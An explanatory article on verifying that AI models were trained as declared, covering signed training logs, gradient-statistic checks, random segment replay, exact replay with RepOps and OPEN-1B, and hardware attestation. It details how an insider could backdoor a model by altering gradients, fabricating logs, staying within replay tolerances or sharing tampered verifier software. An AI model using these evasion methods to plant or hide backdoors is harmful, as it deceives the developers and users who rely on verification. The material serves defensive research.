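The Australian government first published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Seven allied agencies endorsed it, including the US National Security Agency. The edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, recommends checking the hashes and digital signatures of both datasets and models. A large model usually consists of many files, so the signer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The agencies warn that, as with software, these checks miss changes made before publication.

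The agencies also tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's training data sources and known limitations. AI-specific formats are still emerging. For the invoice model, the list might include the base model, the collection of scans and the training libraries.

A signed log can also show what happened during training. The training software records the hashes of the dataset and the code, the examples in each batch, and the hash of every checkpoint. To commit to a long log, the trainer combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. After the trainer publishes the root somewhere they can't edit it, they can't replace a checkpoint without anyone noticing, because the root would no longer match.

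### What an insider could still falsify

An attacker who takes over the invoice company's training cluster can train on one dataset and log the hash of another, because the cluster writes the log and holds the signing key. The published root prevents the attacker from changing this false entry later, but it doesn't reveal that the entry is false.

The attacker may not need to falsify the log. If an extension like AiSPY alters the gradients in memory, the dataset, code and checkpoints can all match their logged hashes even though the last checkpoint is the backdoored model.

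Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether more detailed records would help. They trained small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights and recorded statistics about the gradient after every batch. One of these statistics measures how far the gradient's entries agree in direction:

η = ḡ² / q,

where ḡ is the average entry and q is the average squared entry. If an attacker flips the sign of a random share s of the entries, q stays the same and ḡ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s. The statistic therefore falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value, or 16% if the attacker flips 30% of the signs. A check on this statistic rejected every run with at least 30% of the signs flipped. At 10%, it caught none of the runs for two of the three types of model.

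The statistical detectors were barely able to catch a trainer who stopped early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier figures. Given one such run and one honest run, they ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Nguyen and colleagues had to repeat some of the training to catch this trainer.

### Repeating parts of the run

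Before training starts, the trainer and the verifier agree on the data, code, settings and random seed. The trainer divides the run into segments of, say, 100 steps, saves a checkpoint at each boundary and commits to all the checkpoints. The verifier then chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeats the steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

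Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, works this way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that proof-of-learning verifiers repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest training usually changes them only a little at a time. An attacker who knows this rule can keep each change small, which is a good reason to choose segments at random instead.

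The trainer must not learn which segments will be checked before committing to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even revealing the choices gradually is risky, because a trainer who has seen the last one can fabricate everything after it. The verifier also has to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the delivered model. Otherwise, a trainer could submit the segments of an honest run with a backdoored model from a different run.

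### The chance of picking an altered segment

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and an attacker has altered 10 of them. If the verifier repeats a random 1%, each altered segment has a 99% chance of escaping. The chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

Repeating 20% of the run raises this chance to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of altered segments.

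| Share of the run repeated | 1 altered segment | 10 altered segments | 100 altered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

These figures hold only if the verifier recognises every altered segment it repeats. If it recognised only half of them, repeating 20% of the run would have about a 65% chance of catching an attacker who had altered 10 segments.

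Sampling works well against a trainer who skips a lot of the work. If a trainer fabricates 10% of a run, checking 29 random segments gives a 95% chance of catching them. With 10 segments, about 35% of such runs should escape. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this, 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. But a trainer who tampered with a single segment would have been caught only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

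An attacker may need to alter only a small share of the training steps. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model and a language model for 10,000 steps and tried to make each give a wrong answer to ten chosen examples. For each example, they altered the gradients in 100 steps. All ten attempts succeeded on both models, and the image model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. If the attack also works when the 100 steps fall in one segment, a verifier who repeats 5% of the run has a 5% chance of catching it.

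Su and colleagues compensate for small samples by making the trainer pay a deposit, which the trainer loses if any sampled segment fails. In their example, a deposit of about $493 makes cheating unprofitable when verifiers repeat 5% of the run. That may deter a company that wants to save computing time, but it would hardly deter an intelligence service, which would gain far more than $493 from a backdoor.

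### Differences the verifier has to accept

The NSA and its partners suggest that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so users can create the model themselves and verify it with a checksum. This works only if training is exactly repeatable, which ordinary training isn't, because of the rounding differences described earlier. Processors can add numbers in different orders, and some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation. The "deterministic mode" in common training software gives the same result every time on one machine, but not necessarily on another type of processor.

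A verifier with different hardware therefore needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error in a segment as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the list of weights at the start, w′ is the trainer's result and ŵ is the verifier's. The bars mean the distance between two lists of weights, so e compares the disagreement with how far the weights moved. The segment passes if e is below a chosen limit.

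Suppose a model has one weight, which starts a training segment at 0.500, and the verifier repeats the segment and gets 0.480. If the limit is 5% of that 0.020 change, the trainer's result can differ from the verifier's by up to 0.001. An attacker could shift the weight by 0.0009 in the same direction in each of 100 such segments and pass every check. Unless later training moved the weight back, the shifts would add up to 0.09, more than four times the change the verifier found in the first segment.

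In practice the limit may have to be much looser. For one type of image model, Nguyen and colleagues set it by repeating honest training runs and got values between 5% and 84%. One partly fabricated segment passed, with an error of 58% against a limit of 65%, because the trainer had carried out 35 of its 50 steps. Even so, their full system wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of this model. It also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier first trains a complete reference model.

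Proof-of-learning has the same weakness. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers whose attacks exploited its tolerance for numerical errors to forge logs it would accept. Su and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain from that tolerance by pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as each check allowed. The table shows how often this worked when the verifier checked the total distance between the weights, as proof-of-learning does.

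| Model | Segments of 1 step | Segments of 100 steps | Segments of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text classifier) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Longer segments require fewer stored checkpoints, but the differences between honest runs also grow, so the limit must rise too. The success rates are probably higher than an attacker would usually achieve, because Su and colleagues chose examples on which the model was already close to changing its answer.

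No attack succeeded against their own method, OVIG, at any of these lengths. It compares gradients instead of weights, and it checks the whole spread of differences because a single total can hide a large change in a few places. They set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of processor, then made those limits three times looser. But they designed both the check and the attack, so another attacker might find an attack they didn't try. They also exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored values, such as running averages of past gradients, which a tampered training library could alter.

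OVIG adds little enough computation to be practical for fine-tuning. Su and colleagues consider a million-step run, divided into 2,000-step segments, that trains about 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights. They estimate that five verifiers repeating 5% of the run would add 14.3% to the computing time. False alarms could be a problem, though. Honest segments almost always passed, but the check rejected 1.1% of them when the researchers reused limits set on a different dataset. The 5% sample contains 25 segments, so at that rate an honest trainer would fail about 24% of audits (1 − 0.989²⁵) if errors were independent.

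Choi and colleagues' 2023 method, proof-of-training-data, tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data that the trainer listed for that part of the run. It relies on the fact that a model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen. The test helps to show that the trainer used the listed data, but not that they used nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues add that it only works for supervised learning, where the examples come with correct answers, and that models may not always memorise recent data. When Su and colleagues tested a simplified version, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check.

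### Exact replay

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by making different processors agree exactly. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the finished model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the small differences. But two processors' results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.49999 and the other gets 2.50001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

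This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and repeating it took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for the weights that proof-of-learning would store. A dishonest trainer could choose some of the rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give too little control to plant a particular backdoor, because the verifier needed to copy only about 20 to 25 of these decisions per step. They leave a full analysis to later work.

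If training is exactly reproducible, two parties can check whether their entire runs match by comparing one hash. If the hashes differ, they compare the checkpoints halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 1,024 segments, ten of these checkpoint comparisons are enough to find the segment where their results first differ.

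Arun and colleagues use a similar search when a client hires two companies to train the same model. A referee finds the first step on which the companies disagree, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The client gets the correct model if at least one company did the work properly. Since both companies carry out every step, even one altered step produces a disagreement. To make the results match, software called RepOps carries out additions in a fixed order on every processor, so it needs no rounding record. RepOps slowed a Llama model with about a billion weights by around 60%, and the client pays for the training twice.

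RepOps comes from Gensyn, a company building a network for training models on other people's computers. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, September 2026) describes using it to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. The team published the dataset, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a tool that repeats any of the 80,957 steps on one machine and should get the same bits. The dataset and a single random seed determine the order of the examples, so an attacker can't quietly choose a harmful order. The seed was 42, a common default, so it's unlikely that anyone searched for a seed that would produce a harmful order.

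Making the run exactly replayable slowed training. Without hashing, the reproducible software ran 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the run's 48 processors. With a hash after every step, it ran 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, processing 169,400 tokens per second instead of 1,136,000. At PyTorch's speed, the nearly 28 days of training would have taken about four. To save time, the developers did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which left the model's loss about 0.2 higher than in a comparable 16-bit run.

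Checking the run also takes a long time. Eight of the processors together handled about 42,100 tokens per second, so one processor would need roughly 15 minutes to check a typical step and 2.4 years to check all 80,957. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. But if there were as many volunteers as steps and each picked one step at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked. Somebody would have to assign the steps and collect the results.

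A cryptographic proof could let the verifier check a training run without repeating any of it. The trainer would produce a short mathematical proof that they had done the agreed calculation, and the verifier could check that proof quickly. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million weights.

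### The verifier's own software

Repeating a run exposes tampering only if the verifier's software doesn't tamper in the same way. In the earlier example, the correct new weight was 0.48, but the malicious extension made it 0.40. A verifier whose software made the same change would also get 0.40, so the two results would match.

| Trainer's software | Verifier's software | Trainer's new weight | Verifier's new weight | Comparison |
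|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.48 | 0.48 | Match |
| Tampered | Clean | 0.40 | 0.48 | Mismatch |
| Tampered | Tampered | 0.40 | 0.40 | Match |
| Clean | Tampered | 0.48 | 0.40 | Mismatch |

In the case in the third row, two honest people can repeat every step, get identical results and still approve a backdoored model, so repeating more segments wouldn't help. The referee in Arun and colleagues' system wouldn't repeat anything, because the two companies would have no disagreement to settle.

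For example, a bug in an early version of Gensyn's training software made part of the calculation return gradients of zero. The developers noticed because another quantity grew steadily over tens of thousands of steps. An auditor who repeated those steps with the same version would presumably have got the same zeros and reported a perfect match.

Donaghy and colleagues claim that their final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared, but this is true only if RepOps is sound. RepOps is proprietary, and auditors use it too. It runs on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors as well as ordinary processors, which gives auditors some protection. An auditor using an Apple computer would see a mismatch if the tampering affected only the Nvidia version, but not if it was in code common to all the versions.

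A stronger check would use a second program, written by other people and built with other tools, much as diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler. To match exactly, the second program would have to follow the same rules as the first for the order of additions, rounding and random numbers. Gensyn or another developer would need to publish those rules in full. A verifier could instead use ordinary software from another source and accept small differences, but an attacker could then exploit the tolerance.

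The NSA and its partners recommend training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and investigating any model that behaves differently from the others. This could reveal a poisoned dataset. But models trained with the same compromised library might all have the same backdoor and show no difference in behavior.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which software was used, without anyone repeating the run. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When a program starts there, the processor calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that only the processor should hold. The verifier checks this attestation against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved training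 software.

Attestation would detect an intruder who replaced the approved program, but not a malicious package that the company had already approved, because the hash would match the expected one. The company can reduce this risk by using reproducible builds to confirm that the approved program matches its source code, and by having people review that source. The program also has to check the hashes of the data it reads, since a correct program can still train on the wrong dataset.

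The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the secrecy of the signing key, because the attestation can't verify this root of trust. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all the security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor, because the attacker can then sign false attestations. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the computer that hosts it.

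Training in a protected environment is also slower, although a verifier who trusted the hardware completely would not need to repeat any of it. A verifier who didn't could repeat a random sample of segments on another manufacturer's processors, using separately written software. A stolen attestation key would not help the attacker pass that check.
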